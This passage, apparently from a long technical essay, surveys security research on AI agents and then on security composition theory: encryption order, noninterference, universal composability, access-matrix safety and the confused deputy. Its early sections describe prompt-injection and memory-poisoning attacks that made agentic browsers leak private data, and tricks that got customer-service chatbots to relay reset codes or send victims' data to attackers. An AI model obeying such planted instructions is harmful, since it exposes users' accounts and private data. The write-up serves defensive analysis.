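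Some of the problems don't require prompt injection. Some agents keep a memory of earlier pages and mix up where the information came from. Roesner and Kohlbrenner suggest that a fake bank site could leave a false phone number in that memory, and the agent might later give it to a user who asks for the bank's number. They did not carry out this attack, but Comet answered one of their questions by combining details from pages on different sites.

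The University of Washington, where both researchers work, reported that Perplexity and OpenAI declined the findings and that Anthropic and Firefox did not respond. Roesner said she had good exchanges with Google, Microsoft and Brave. Microsoft helped fund the research, and its browser did comparatively well, but so did Brave and Firefox. The results follow from what each agent could do on the test pages.

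OpenAI's reason for declining was that the researchers had no complete prompt injection attack. The objection is partly fair, because when they tested page instructions, the researchers told the agent to follow the page, which a real victim would be unlikely to do. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment that answers much of the objection. Agents handled private information on one simulated site, such as a bank or a pharmacy, and then did a routine task on another site where an attacker had planted instructions. A run counted as a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted onto the second site. Atlas leaked in 99 of 150 runs. Comet leaked in 92 of 150 with one language model and 100 of 150 with another. Atlas did worst on imitation Google Forms, where the attacker controlled the whole page and 29 of 30 runs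 leaked.

When Wang and colleagues removed the planted instructions, the leaks between separate pages stopped. But in another test, with no attacker involved, they embedded one site in another and asked BrowserOS, an open-source browser with an agent, to write a summary of the page in a text box. The agent copied the embedded site's data into the outer site every time. A person might well have wanted the summary without wanting the outer site to receive its contents.

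Extending the same-origin policy to agents would close this gap, but agents could still expose data within a single site. Wang and colleagues built a check called SOPGuard that asks the user before data crosses from one site to another, and it eliminated the leaks in their tests. *SPIDES* (2026) describes a test on a simulated social network in which a private message contained an instruction to copy the user's recovery email address into their public profile. The agent published the address in all 25 runs, and SOPGuard raised no alarm because the data never left the site. The same-origin policy isn't designed to protect one part of a site from another. Users were mostly responsible for not publishing their own secrets, and the agent had taken over that responsibility too.

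The clearest change since the study is the end of Atlas. Stan's *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI would close the browser on August 9. The closure was a cut to side projects, not a security fix. According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes* (2026), OpenAI was moving some of the agent's features into the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. An extension isn't necessarily safer. Roesner and Kohlbrenner considered the Claude for Chrome extension particularly risky because it could run its own code in any page.

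Google had already described a restriction that limits its agent to sites related to the task, but the researchers could not tell how Chrome decides which sites are related or whether a malicious page could influence the decision. During the study, Google also added the mode that lets the agent type on pages. The leaks that Wang and colleagues measured suggest that Perplexity's Comet was still vulnerable almost a year after Brave's first report.

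The problem extends beyond the browsers in these two studies. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes working attacks that steal data and confuse login sessions, and recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. The security firm did not name the products because their makers declined to coordinate the disclosure.

### Customer-service chatbots

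Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the bug-bounty company Intigriti, spent a few weekends in 2026 testing companies' customer-service agents. He earned more than $50,000 in bug bounties, which are rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes the methods but leaves most of the companies unnamed, so it is hard to tell which flaws earned the money and which companies have repaired them.

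Several of the flaws arose because two programs read the same email address differently. In one, the mail system correctly verified that a message came from the attacker's domain. The AI agent then took the customer's identity from another part of the message, where the attacker had written the victim's address. The agent treated the mail system's check as if it had verified that address, and sent the victim's data to the attacker.

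Another flaw gave an attacker extra guesses at a one-time code. A chatbot asked for an emailed code before changing a phone number and allowed only a few guesses. The code and the limit were each reasonable, but they identified accounts differently. The chatbot counted guesses separately for each spelling of an email address, although mail systems treat some spellings as the same mailbox. The attacker could therefore write the victim's address another way and get three more attempts at the same code.

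De Ceukelaire also found a version of the Comet problem in support mailboxes. A company often uses its public support address to register accounts with other services, so their password-reset codes arrive in the same mailbox as customers' questions. If an AI agent reads this mailbox, an attacker can email it an instruction about the next message from a certain service, then request a password reset there, and the agent passes on the code. The service sent the code to the correct address, but the code stays secret only if the agent, which takes requests from strangers, doesn't reveal it.

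Human approval didn't reliably prevent such failures. An email can contain one version of a message for display and another in plain text. De Ceukelaire describes cases in which the employee saw and approved a harmless request while the agent read and acted on a different one.

### The cases compared by failed assumption

In some of these cases, the evidence was genuine but the system attached it to the wrong person. In others, an agent joined two channels that were supposed to stay separate, such as a login page and the mailbox that receives its codes. An agent can also use the user's authority to carry out an outsider's instructions, which the system then accepts as the user's own. Programmers call a program misled in this way a confused deputy. These kinds overlap. For example, Comet's agent needed the user's open Gmail session to join the two channels. The table lists each case under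 the assumption whose failure mattered most. ServiceNow appears twice because the initial access and the later harm had different causes.

| Case | Control that did its job | Assumption that failed | Kind of failure | Exploitation and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram account recovery | Emailed code or reset link | The mailbox belongs to the account holder | Wrong identity bound to evidence | Exploited; Meta disabled the tool |
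| ServiceNow, the way in | Matching an address to an account | The connecting program knows who is typing | Wrong identity bound to evidence | None known; ServiceNow changed the secret |
| ServiceNow, the agent's actions | User permissions and confirmation | The requests and approvals come from that user | Authority borrowed from the user | None known; ServiceNow removed the agent |
| Comet | Emailed login code | Whoever reads the code is trying to log in | Two channels joined in one agent | Demonstration only; early fixes incomplete |
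| Atlas in Agent Mode | Same-origin policy for scripts | Only the user carries data between sites | Authority borrowed from the user | Demonstration only; OpenAI closed the browser but kept some agent features |
| Chatbots, sender check | Verification of the sending domain | The agent reads the same sender as the mail system | Wrong identity bound to evidence | Found in paid testing; repairs not described |
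| Chatbots, support mailbox | Reset code sent to the registered address | Strangers can't direct whoever reads the mailbox | Two channels joined in one agent | Found in paid testing; repairs not described |

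## When do secure parts make a secure whole?

Long before companies gave AI agents access to accounts, cryptographers showed that two secure mechanisms can fail when connected. Their cases are easier to judge than those at Meta or ServiceNow because cryptographers define each guarantee mathematically and can prove whether a combination preserves it. They have also found conditions under which the guarantees are always preserved.

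### The order of encryption and authentication

People who exchange messages over the internet usually don't want anyone else to read them or change them on the way. Encryption keeps the messages secret. To reveal changes, the sender attaches a *message authentication code*, a short tag computed from the message and a secret key. The recipient, who has the same key, recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two differ.

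In a chosen-plaintext attack, an attacker can obtain encryptions of any messages they like, then picks two messages and receives an encryption of one of them. An encryption scheme is secure against this attack if the attacker can't tell which message was encrypted with a probability noticeably better than 1/2. Such a scheme needs some randomness, so that the same message encrypts differently each time. An authentication code is secure against chosen-message attack if someone who has seen valid tags for any messages they like still can't produce a valid tag for a new message. A code can meet this definition without keeping the message secret.

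Now suppose a sender encrypts a message x, computes a tag on the same x, and sends the two side by side:

C = Enc(x), T = Auth(x), send (C, T).

Many authentication codes are deterministic, meaning that the same message and key always give the same tag. If a burglar alarm encrypts "all quiet" every minute and sends it with a tag computed from the unencrypted message, an eavesdropper sees a new ciphertext each time but the same tag. When the tag changes, the eavesdropper learns that the message has changed. This is a compositional failure in the strict sense, because both parts still meet their specifications. The ciphertext alone reveals nothing, and nobody can forge a tag. The mistake is to assume that nothing sent with the ciphertext depends on the message.

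*Authenticated Encryption* (Bellare and Namprempre, 2000) works out which guarantees hold under each of three ways of combining the parts. The table gives the results as presented in lecture slides of the same title. "Yes" means the guarantee holds for every pair of secure parts, and "no" means it fails for at least one pair. SSH is a protocol for logging in to remote computers, SSL and its successor TLS protect websites, and IPSec protects traffic between networks.

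| Order | Used in | Hides messages from an eavesdropper | Rejects forged messages | Rejects altered ciphertexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt the message and tag the message | SSH | No | Yes | No |
| Tag the message, then encrypt both | SSL/TLS | Yes | Yes | No |
| Encrypt the message, then tag the ciphertext | IPSec | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The final "yes" requires a slightly stronger authentication code, for which an attacker can't even find a new tag for an old message.

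*The Order of Encryption and Authentication for Protecting Communications* (Krawczyk, 2001) showed that a recipient can give a message away by accepting an altered ciphertext that still decrypts to the original message. In the paper's counterexample, the sender tags the message, then replaces each 0 with the pair 00 and each 1 with either 01 or 10. The sender encrypts the result by combining it with a random pad, which hides it perfectly from anyone who only listens. An attacker then flips both bits of one pair in the ciphertext, and the same two bits flip when the recipient decrypts it.

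| Original bit | Encoded pair | Pair after tampering | Recipient's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 | 11, which has no meaning | Rejects the message |
| 1 | 01 or 10 | 10 or 01, which still means 1 | Accepts the message |

If the bit was 1, the recipient recovers exactly the message the sender tagged, so the tag is correct. The attacker only has to notice whether the recipient reports an error. If a program sent the same password repeatedly, the attacker would be able to learn it one bit at a time. The tag is meant to protect the message from changes, but checking it reveals the message's contents. Krawczyk remarks that the tag in a sense makes things worse, because a failed authentication is easier to observe than a garbled message.

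Encrypting first and tagging the ciphertext prevents both leaks. The tag is computed from the ciphertext, which already hides the message. The recipient also checks the tag before decrypting, so it rejects a tampered message the same way whatever the message contains.

The theorem behind this, which Krawczyk had proved with Ran Canetti, requires encryption that is secure against chosen-plaintext attack and an authentication code that is secure against chosen-message attack. The two must use independent keys that the sender and recipient have shared securely. Each message needs a unique identifier, such as a sequence number, and the authentication tag must cover both the identifier and the ciphertext. The recipient must check the identifier and the tag before decrypting.

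### Correct proofs and wrong assumptions

Krawczyk also proved that tagging first is safe with two common kinds of encryption, and concluded that the versions of SSL then in use were safe. In a message to the group that maintains TLS, Krawczyk (2014) wrote that the technical results were correct but the conclusion about SSL and TLS was wrong. The proof assumed that TLS encoded the message before computing the tag, but TLS computed the tag first, then encoded, then encrypted, as in the counterexample. By then, attackers had found practical ways to exploit the encoding, which in TLS is the padding added to fill out a message.

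A similar mistake got into ISO 19772, an international standard that used the recommended order. It cited Bellare and Namprempre's work to support encrypting first and tagging the ciphertext. *Reconsidering Generic Composition* (Namprempre, Rogaway and Shrimpton, 2014) showed that the standard's scheme was trivial to break. The original theorem covers encryption schemes that make their own random choices. Practical schemes usually take a starting value from outside. The theorem applies to them only if that value is random and the tag covers it, and the standard required neither.

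Namprempre and colleagues then examined 160 ways to combine such a scheme with an authentication code. Eight were always secure with good bounds, two were secure with weaker bounds, two remained unresolved, and 148 were meaningless or wrong. They stress that Bellare and Namprempre had stated their result clearly, but readers had shortened it to a slogan about order and dropped the conditions. The standard's editors were revising the standard in response.

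The order alone doesn't determine whether a system is secure. According to the lecture slides, the file-compression program WinZip used the recommended order and was still insecure, because people used it in ways the security model didn't cover. SSH used an order that is insecure in general, but it included a message counter in what it tagged, so repeated messages got different tags. This fixed one weakness, but Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2002), in *Breaking and Provably Repairing the SSH Authenticated Encryption Scheme*, still found SSH's mechanism insecure because of another. They proved that modified versions were secure. According to the slides, the popular program OpenSSH included the repairs from 2003 but didn't make them the default until 2009.

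### Two protocols that share a key

Connecting two complete protocols, even unintentionally, can also break them. *Protocol Interactions and the Chosen Protocol Attack* (Kelsey, Schneier and Wagner, 1998) describes an attacker who designs a new protocol to use the same keys as an existing one. The new protocol can be very strong by itself and still undo the security of the old one.

In an invented example, a bank logs customers in by sending a random number, which the customer's device signs with a secret key. A shop offers digital receipts, and the same device signs any receipt number the shop supplies, using the same key. The receipt system works well because only the customer can sign. But a dishonest shop can start a login at the bank in the customer's name, pass off the bank's random number as a receipt number, and send the customer's signature back to the bank. The bank's protocol depended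 on the key never signing a stranger's number for any other purpose.

The same idea works against almost any protocol in which someone proves their identity with a secret. A designer takes a new, unrelated protocol and adds a step where the user answers the old protocol's challenges. Those answers would be worthless to a thief if the old protocol didn't exist, so an analyst who examined only the new protocol would find no fault. Testing the old protocol couldn't reveal the problem either, because the new one may not exist yet.

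Designers can prevent such interactions by using a separate cryptographic key for each purpose or by including the purpose in the data the key signs. Security keys already tie each signature to one site, but a one-time code that a user types in is not tied to a site. If a service accepts the same code to confirm an email address and to authorise a password reset, someone permitted only to confirm the address can also reset the password.

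### Noninterference

In the 1980s, researchers who designed computers for classified information wanted a guarantee that people with low clearance could learn nothing about what people with high clearance were doing. *Noninterference* means that secret inputs have no effect on what public users can observe. For systems that behave partly at random, Daryl McCullough proposed a generalised version, which *Theory GeneralizedNoninterference*, a formalisation for the proof checker Isabelle, restates. Let t be any sequence of events so far, and let L(t) be the set of all sequences of public events that could follow it. The system is secure if, for every t and every secret input x,

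L(t) = L(t followed by x).

A public user then can't rule out any possible sequence of past events by watching, because everything they see could have happened with or without the secret input.

*Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) showed that two systems can each have this property and still leak when connected. A simplified version uses two boxes, A and B. Each box receives secret inputs from its users and exchanges secret messages with whatever is connected to it, sending messages at random times. It counts all these inputs and messages. Box A issues a public stop signal, and box B receives one from outside. At the signal, each box publicly outputs whether its count is odd or even.

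Neither announcement by itself reveals anything about the secret inputs under this definition. Whatever the users did, the box could have sent one more random message before the signal, so "odd" and "even" both remain possible.

Now connect the boxes, so that each box's messages go to the other and A's stop signal stops both. Suppose A has received a secret inputs, B has received b, and m messages have passed between them. Each message adds one to both counts, so A's count is a + m and B's is b + m. Adding the two gives

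(a + m) + (b + m) = a + b + 2m,

which is odd exactly when a + b is odd. With seven messages and one secret input at A, the counts are 8 and 7, so A announces "even" and B announces "odd". Anyone who hears both announcements knows that there was at least one secret input. The random messages had hidden the inputs from an observer of a single box, but the connection gives the observer two counts with the same random messages in them, and these cancel out.

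The leak depends on messages going both ways. If only A could send messages to B, B's own random messages would go elsewhere and still disguise its count. In *The composability of non-interference*, Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition if there is no feedback. They also gave a method of connecting systems that preserves noninterference when there is feedback.

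McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, proposed requiring each part to meet a stricter property called restrictiveness, and argued that any collection of restrictive systems forms a restrictive whole. Box B isn't restrictive. If a secret input arrives immediately before the stop signal, B has no time to send another random message, so the input changes the announcement. Shi, McDermid and Moffett (1993), in *Applying noninterference to composition of systems*, objected that requiring such a property may exclude components that would be harmless in the system where an engineer wants to use them. They proposed taking the actual connections into account.

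### Why secrecy is harder to compose than a rule

An investigator with a complete log of one run of a system can tell whether that run broke a rule such as "never send a reset link to an address that was not on file". The system obeys the rule if every possible run does. Computer scientists call such a rule a trace property, where a trace is the record of one run.

To check whether a system keeps a secret, an investigator has to compare runs. Suppose an account-recovery assistant should not reveal whether an email address has an account. It might reply "we have sent a code if the account exists" or "please check your spelling", and a log of either reply alone shows nothing wrong. The assistant reveals which addresses have accounts only if it gives one reply for registered addresses and the other for unregistered ones.

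Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the term *hyperproperty* in 2008 for requirements on a system's whole set of runs. According to the project summary *Verification of Hyperproperties* (2014), on the research site CPS-VO, the older theory of program correctness can't directly verify some important security policies because they are hyperproperties. An agreement on average response time is also a hyperproperty, since one slow reply doesn't break it.

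The difference matters when someone connects parts. Connecting a part to others usually removes some of its possible runs, because it now receives only the inputs its neighbours produce. Write S for the set of a part's runs when it stands alone, S′ for those that remain after connection, and P for the runs a rule allows. If every run in S obeyed the rule, so does every run in S′:

if S′ ⊆ S and S ⊆ P, then S′ ⊆ P.

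No comparable argument works for noninterference. A secret stays hidden because other runs look the same to the observer, and removing those runs can expose it. In McCullough's example, each box alone could have announced either result. Connecting the boxes removed the runs in which their announcements differed without a secret input, so an observer who saw a difference could tell that someone had entered one.

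Some secrecy requirements still hold when runs are removed. If public outputs must be determined by public inputs alone, then any two runs with the same public inputs have the same public outputs, and removing other runs can't change that. But requirements that rely on a secret being one of several possibilities fall outside the usual division into "nothing bad happens" and "something good eventually happens". McLean (1996) explained in *A general theory of composition for a class of "possibilistic" properties* that they therefore needed their own composition theory.

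### Universal composability

Cryptography produced a more general solution. *Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2001) proposed a framework in which a protocol that meets its definition of security still meets it when it becomes part of a larger system. The framework compares a real protocol with an imaginary one that is secure by design. An earlier version, *A unified framework for analyzing security of protocols* (Canetti, 2000), covered protocols running alongside any other protocols.

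In the imaginary version, a perfectly trustworthy party called an *ideal functionality* carries out the task for everyone. For private messaging, it could take a message from the sender, deliver it to the recipient, and reveal only its length to an attacker. The real protocol has no such party, so it has to achieve the same result by exchanging data over a network.

Three other programs take part in the comparison. The *adversary* controls the network and any participants it has corrupted. The *environment* represents everything outside the protocol, including the users who choose the inputs and read the outputs, and all the other software they run. It can communicate with the adversary throughout. The *simulator* replaces the adversary in the ideal version. It must produce everything the real adversary would have shown the environment, using only what the ideal functionality discloses.

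At the end the environment outputs 1 or 0, which amounts to a guess about which version it was dealing with. A protocol π *realises* an ideal functionality F if for every adversary there is a simulator such that, for every environment, the difference

|Pr[output 1 with π and the adversary] − Pr[output 1 with F and the simulator]|

is negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial as the keys get longer. The adversary, simulator and environment must all be efficient programs. If this holds, an attacker can't accomplish anything against the real protocol that they couldn't also accomplish against the ideal one.

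The burglar alarm can be used to test the definition. The environment tosses a coin and sends the same message twice for heads, or two different messages of equal length for tails. It then outputs 1 if the tags match after heads or differ after tails. When the sender computes the tags from the messages themselves, the environment outputs 1 almost every time. In the ideal version, the simulator has to invent the tags knowing only the messages' lengths, which are equal whichever way the coin lands. Its tags therefore don't depend on the coin, and the environment outputs 1 exactly half the time. The two probabilities differ by about 1/2, so the protocol fails the definition, although it would pass an ordinary test of the encryption alone.

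#### The composition theorem

Suppose a larger protocol ρ, such as an online payment, uses the ideal functionality F for its messages, and an engineer replaces F with a protocol π that realises it. Canetti's composition theorem shows that, given a suitable simulator, no environment can distinguish ρ using π from ρ using F. Anything the engineer has proved about the ideal design in this framework therefore also holds for the real one.

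The proof works by contradiction. If some environment could detect the replacement, then that environment and the rest of the payment protocol, combined into one program, would form an environment that can tell π from F. By definition, no such environment exists. An analyst can replace many copies one after another in the same way. If each replacement changes the probability that the environment outputs 1 by at most ε, then n replacements change it by at most nε. For a thousand copies and ε = 2⁻⁸⁰, the total change is at most about 2⁻⁷⁰.

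The theorem is consistent with Kelsey and colleagues, who can design a harmful companion for a secure protocol, because that companion shares state with the protocol. The basic theorem requires each copy of a protocol to keep its keys and other internal data to itself and to interact with other programs only through its declared inputs and outputs. Two protocols that use one signing key don't meet this condition, so it isn't enough to prove each one secure as if it had its own key. An analyst can instead treat the pair as a single protocol and prove that secure, or prove separately that this particular kind of sharing is harmless.

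#### Commitments and trusted setup

The definition is so demanding that, for some tasks, no protocol can meet it in the plain model, where the parties begin with nothing that both of them trust. One such task is *commitment*, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. One person commits to a bit, 0 or 1, and reveals it later. The recipient can't read the bit before then, and the sender can't change it. In 2001, Canetti and Fischlin proved in *Universally Composable Commitments* that no two-party protocol realises an ideal commitment in the plain model.

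The argument starts with a dishonest sender. In the ideal version, the simulator has to put the sender's bit in the trusted party's envelope at the moment of commitment, so it must work out the bit from the messages the sender has just sent. In the plain model, it has only the information an ordinary recipient would have. If the simulator can extract the bit, a dishonest recipient can therefore run the same program to learn an honest sender's bit before the sender reveals it, and the commitment hides nothing. The simulator can't rewind the conversation and try again, as simulators do in many older proofs, because the environment is taking part in it live.

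A trusted setup, such as a random public string that neither party chose, avoids this impossibility result. In the ideal version, the simulator creates the string and can build in a secret, unknown to any real recipient, that lets it open envelopes. Canetti and Fischlin constructed commitments this way. Their security depends on whoever produces the string, who becomes what engineers call a *trusted component*, a part whose failure would by itself break the security claim. *New Notions of Security* (Prabhakaran and Sahai, 2004) does without the setup by changing the definition to give the adversary and environment some extra computing power. This provides a different guarantee and does not refute the impossibility result.

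### Assumptions and guarantees

Universal composability requires a designer to describe an ideal version of the task and prove that the real one matches it. A simpler method works for rules that apply to single runs. An *assume–guarantee contract* states what a part assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs if that assumption holds. Abadi and Lamport (1994) explain in *Open Systems in TLA* that the assumption is necessary because no system will behave as intended in a sufficiently hostile environment. A useful specification therefore has to state which environments it covers. The idea is older, and *A Logical View of Composition* cites principles from 1981 and 1984 for combining such specifications.

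*Composing Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1993) sets out two conditions for proving something about a whole system this way. Suppose each part i guarantees Mᵢ under its own assumption Eᵢ, and an engineer wants to prove that the whole system guarantees M under assumption E. The engineer must show that the parts' guarantees together imply M, and that each Eᵢ follows from E and the parts' guarantees.

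Applying the method to the Instagram takeovers quickly reveals the gap. The reset link was safe only if it went to the account holder's mailbox. Without a working check against the address on file, that condition doesn't follow from the parts' guarantees. It doesn't follow from E either, because E can't include the assumption that strangers will enter honest addresses. An attempted proof would have failed at this step, even if every part had passed its own tests.

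Contracts that depend on each other in a circle are harder to handle. Suppose one program controls a number c and another controls d, and both numbers start at 0. The first contract is "if d always stays 0, then c always stays 0", and the second is the same with c and d swapped. Together, these contracts don't guarantee that both numbers stay at 0. If c changes to 1 and d changes a moment later, neither program has broken its contract, because each contract requires one number to stay 0 only if the other always does.

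A contract of the form "E implies M" lets a part break its guarantee M now if its environment breaks the assumption E later. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) solves this by requiring M to stay true at least one step longer than E. If d was 0 up to step n, then c must still be 0 at step n + 1, and vice versa. Both start at 0, so neither can change first, and both stay at 0 forever.

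Circular reasoning of this kind works for rules about what must never happen, but not for promises that something will eventually happen. If each program promises to change its number to 1 eventually, provided that the other does, both can wait forever without breaking the promise. Two support departments would have the same problem if each promised to reopen a case once the other had approved it.

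Leslie Lamport later became sceptical about how often such proofs are worthwhile. In *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder*, he argues that it is usually easier to reason about the complete system at once. This is good advice for an engineer who has a description of the complete system. A company that connects its database to another company's language model doesn't have one, so contracts between the parts may be the only practical option.

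### How much of this applies to AI agents?

Canetti's framework and assume–guarantee proofs both need precise specifications, and nobody has one for an AI agent. A specification for a support assistant would have to define the right response to every possible conversation. Without an ideal functionality to compare it with, the assistant can't be one of the secure parts in Canetti's theorem. But the theorem doesn't require a specification of the environment or the adversary, so an analyst can model the agent as part of either one.

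The theorem applies directly when the agent is treated as part of the environment, because the environment can be any efficient program and a language model is a program. A protocol that realises its ideal functionality therefore keeps its guarantee when an AI agent chooses the inputs, even if the agent is following instructions planted on a web page. However, that guarantee may be the wrong one. If the functionality is "deliver a reset link privately to whatever address the caller gives", a perfect implementation would have delivered the Instagram reset links privately to the attackers. The designer would have to specify "an address that was on file before the conversation began" to rule that out.

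A more cautious analyst can treat the agent as hostile and assume that an attacker controls everything it can read or do. Under that assumption, Instagram's second factor still keeps strangers out, if Meta's account is right, but emailed codes don't protect a Comet user with an open mailbox. Both judgements apply the cryptographic model only informally, and proving them would require exact specifications of the services, which the companies haven't published. The method can show that a hostile agent couldn't steal an account, but not that a support agent will help the rightful owner, because a hostile agent could refuse everyone.

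Login and recovery don't meet the theorem's condition on shared state. Recovery changes the password that the login page checks, and a new email address changes who can use recovery next time. An analyst therefore can't prove the two procedures secure separately and then cite Canetti for the combination. The analysis has to treat login and recovery as one protocol with one ideal functionality, such as "only the account holder can change what opens the account". The combination may still be secure, but the separate proofs don't establish that. A shared mailbox is closely analogous to a shared signing key, since in both cases evidence produced for one purpose can serve another.

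Assume–guarantee reasoning transfers more easily, because it allows a part with a very weak guarantee. The analyst can assume nothing about the agent except that it makes tool calls its interface accepts, in any order and with any contents. If the analyst can prove that the fixed controls still enforce a rule across the pipeline, the proof holds even after the company replaces the model. Finding such a proof can be difficult, and for some permission systems no general procedure can decide whether a series of allowed steps could ever lead to a forbidden one. A proof may also have to assume that the agent ignores planted instructions, which agents often failed to do in Wang and colleagues' browser tests. Some newer designs include contracts for the agents themselves, but writing a contract doesn't ensure that the agent will follow it.

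An agent usually reads the result of one tool call before choosing the next, so the pipeline contains feedback, and the noninterference theorem for systems without feedback doesn't apply. A particular agent might leak secrets the way McCullough's boxes do, but an engineer would have to test that system or prove a result about it to find out.

Suppose an account owner has lost every password, device and mailbox, and can offer nothing that an impostor couldn't. Any recovery procedure that lets the owner in will then also let the impostor in, whether a person, a script or an AI agent carries it out. The service can avoid this only by arranging some evidence in advance. The impossibility of commitments without a trusted setup is similar, but it is only an analogy for account recovery.

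## Can permitted steps be shown never to add up to a forbidden one?

Access control determines who may do what to which file, account or device. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved that no general procedure can tell, for every system, whether a series of steps permitted by its access rules could give someone a forbidden right. Engineers can still check many particular systems, including a simple model of the Instagram recovery tool.

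### The access matrix

An access matrix is a table with a row for every subject, such as a user or a running program, and a column for every object, such as a file. Subjects count as objects too, so they also have columns. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object, such as "read" or "own".

Rights change only through a fixed set of commands. A command tests whether certain cells contain certain rights. If they do, it enters or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. In one of the paper's examples, the owner of a file can let a friend read it:

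if "own" is in (owner, file), then enter "read" into (friend, file).

Suppose Sam owns a file and uses this command to let Joe read it. Joe can't pass the right on, because he isn't the owner. If a programmer later adds a command that lets any reader share a file, the right Sam gave Joe can spread to everyone, even though both commands still make their intended checks.

A command *leaks* a right if it adds that right to a cell that didn't already contain it. The starting matrix is *safe* for a right if no sequence of commands, however long, can leak it. Owners are supposed to share some rights, so an analyst first removes the trusted subjects from the matrix and then asks what the others could do. The model doesn't fix the order of commands, so it suits an AI agent that chooses its own next step.

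### Why no general procedure exists

The proof uses Turing machines, simple mathematical models of a computer. A Turing machine has an endless tape of cells, each containing one symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time. Its rules determine what to write, which way to move the head and which state to enter next, based on the current state and symbol. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it will ever reach a designated final state.

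Harrison and colleagues showed that an access matrix can simulate any Turing machine. Each tape cell becomes a subject that owns the next, which keeps the cells in order. The symbols and the machine's states become rights that subjects hold over themselves. The table shows one move, under the rule "in state q, reading X, write Y, move left and enter state p". A right called "end" marks the last cell used so far.

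| Tape cell | Rights over itself before the move | Rights after the move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | W | W, p |
| 2 | X, q | Y |
| 3 | Y | Y |
| 4 | Z, end | Z, end |

A single command checks for q and X in the relevant cells, then makes this change. When the head moves past the last tape cell, another command creates a new subject. At most one command's conditions hold at any time, so the matrix has to follow the machine step by step. The right that represents the final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that decided safety for every access system would therefore also decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

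Safety can be undecidable even for one fixed set of commands, because such a set can imitate a universal Turing machine, which runs any program. Purdue University's lecture *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* adds that safety remains undecidable for monotonic systems, in which nobody can revoke rights.

Despite the theorem, a particular system may be safe, and someone may be able to prove it. Harrison and colleagues compare the theorem with a result about grammars. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but people have proved that the grammars of particular programming languages are unambiguous. Harrison and colleagues advise people who verify operating systems to consider individual or restricted cases.

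### Restricted systems

One restricted case is a system in which each command performs only one operation. A command can then create an object or enter a right, but not both, so new objects start with no rights to distinguish them. This limits the length of the shortest command sequence that leaks a right, and an algorithm can try every sequence up to that length. The original proof assumed that deletions could be ignored. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found that this assumption was wrong and corrected the proof. Harrison and colleagues admitted that single-operation systems are too limited for most real uses.

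The question is also decidable for a system that can't create new subjects or objects, because its matrix has a fixed size. Two subjects, three objects and three rights give 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 yes-or-no entries and 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible matrices, which a computer can search easily. Ten subjects, 20 objects and three rights give 600 entries and about 10¹⁸⁰ matrices. Harrison and colleagues proved that this version of the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. Every known method can take exponential time.

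The *take–grant* model is much easier to check. Snyder (1980) explains in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* that researchers developed it in response to the 1976 result. The model represents rights as labelled arrows between subjects and objects, and four rules can change them. A subject with a "take" right over another subject or object can copy the rights that the other holds. A "grant" right lets its holder pass rights on. Subjects can also create new subjects or objects and remove their own rights.

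These rules allow surprising transfers. Suppose Ann has a grant right over Carl, and Carl can read a file. It looks as if Ann can give Carl rights but never receive any from him. They can get around this in four steps:

1. Ann creates a folder over which she has take and grant rights.
2. She gives Carl a grant right over the folder.
3. Carl grants the folder the right to read the file.
4. Ann takes that right from the folder.

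If everyone in the system is an active subject, Ann can obtain a right whenever a chain of take or grant arrows connects her to someone who already has it, whichever way each arrow points. A program can search for such a chain in time proportional to the size of the graph, even though the rules allow unlimited new objects. *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) presents an early algorithm of this kind. Graphs that include passive objects need a more complicated condition, but checking it still takes linear time.

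The connection test assumes that everybody cooperates, as Carl did. Snyder also works out when someone can steal a right, meaning get it without any of its original holders granting it. A holder may still help in other ways, because someone could have tricked them.

### The confused deputy

A program can also be tricked into using its rights for somebody else. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from about eleven years earlier at the computing company Tymshare. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, recorded usage statistics in its home directory, so the company had given it permission to write files there. The billing records were in the same directory.

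Users of the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Hardy says the output code was correct when written and became wrong when the company gave the compiler its extra permission.

Checking file names would not have been a good fix, because the directory contained other sensitive files and some users might have had legitimate reasons to write there. Tymshare instead let programs state whether they were using their own authority or the user's, but some programs soon needed more than two kinds of authority.

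Hardy's remedy is a *capability*, a reference that both identifies an object and gives permission to use it. The compiler would have a capability for the statistics file and would receive another from the user for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler, and typing the file's name would not give the compiler access to it.

In the Instagram takeovers, the attacker's email address was also just a name, and the recovery system supplied the authority to send a reset link there. In a capability design, the tool that sends links would accept only mailbox references that the account database issues for addresses already on file. An attacker could still type any address into the chat, but the tool would not accept typed text as a destination.

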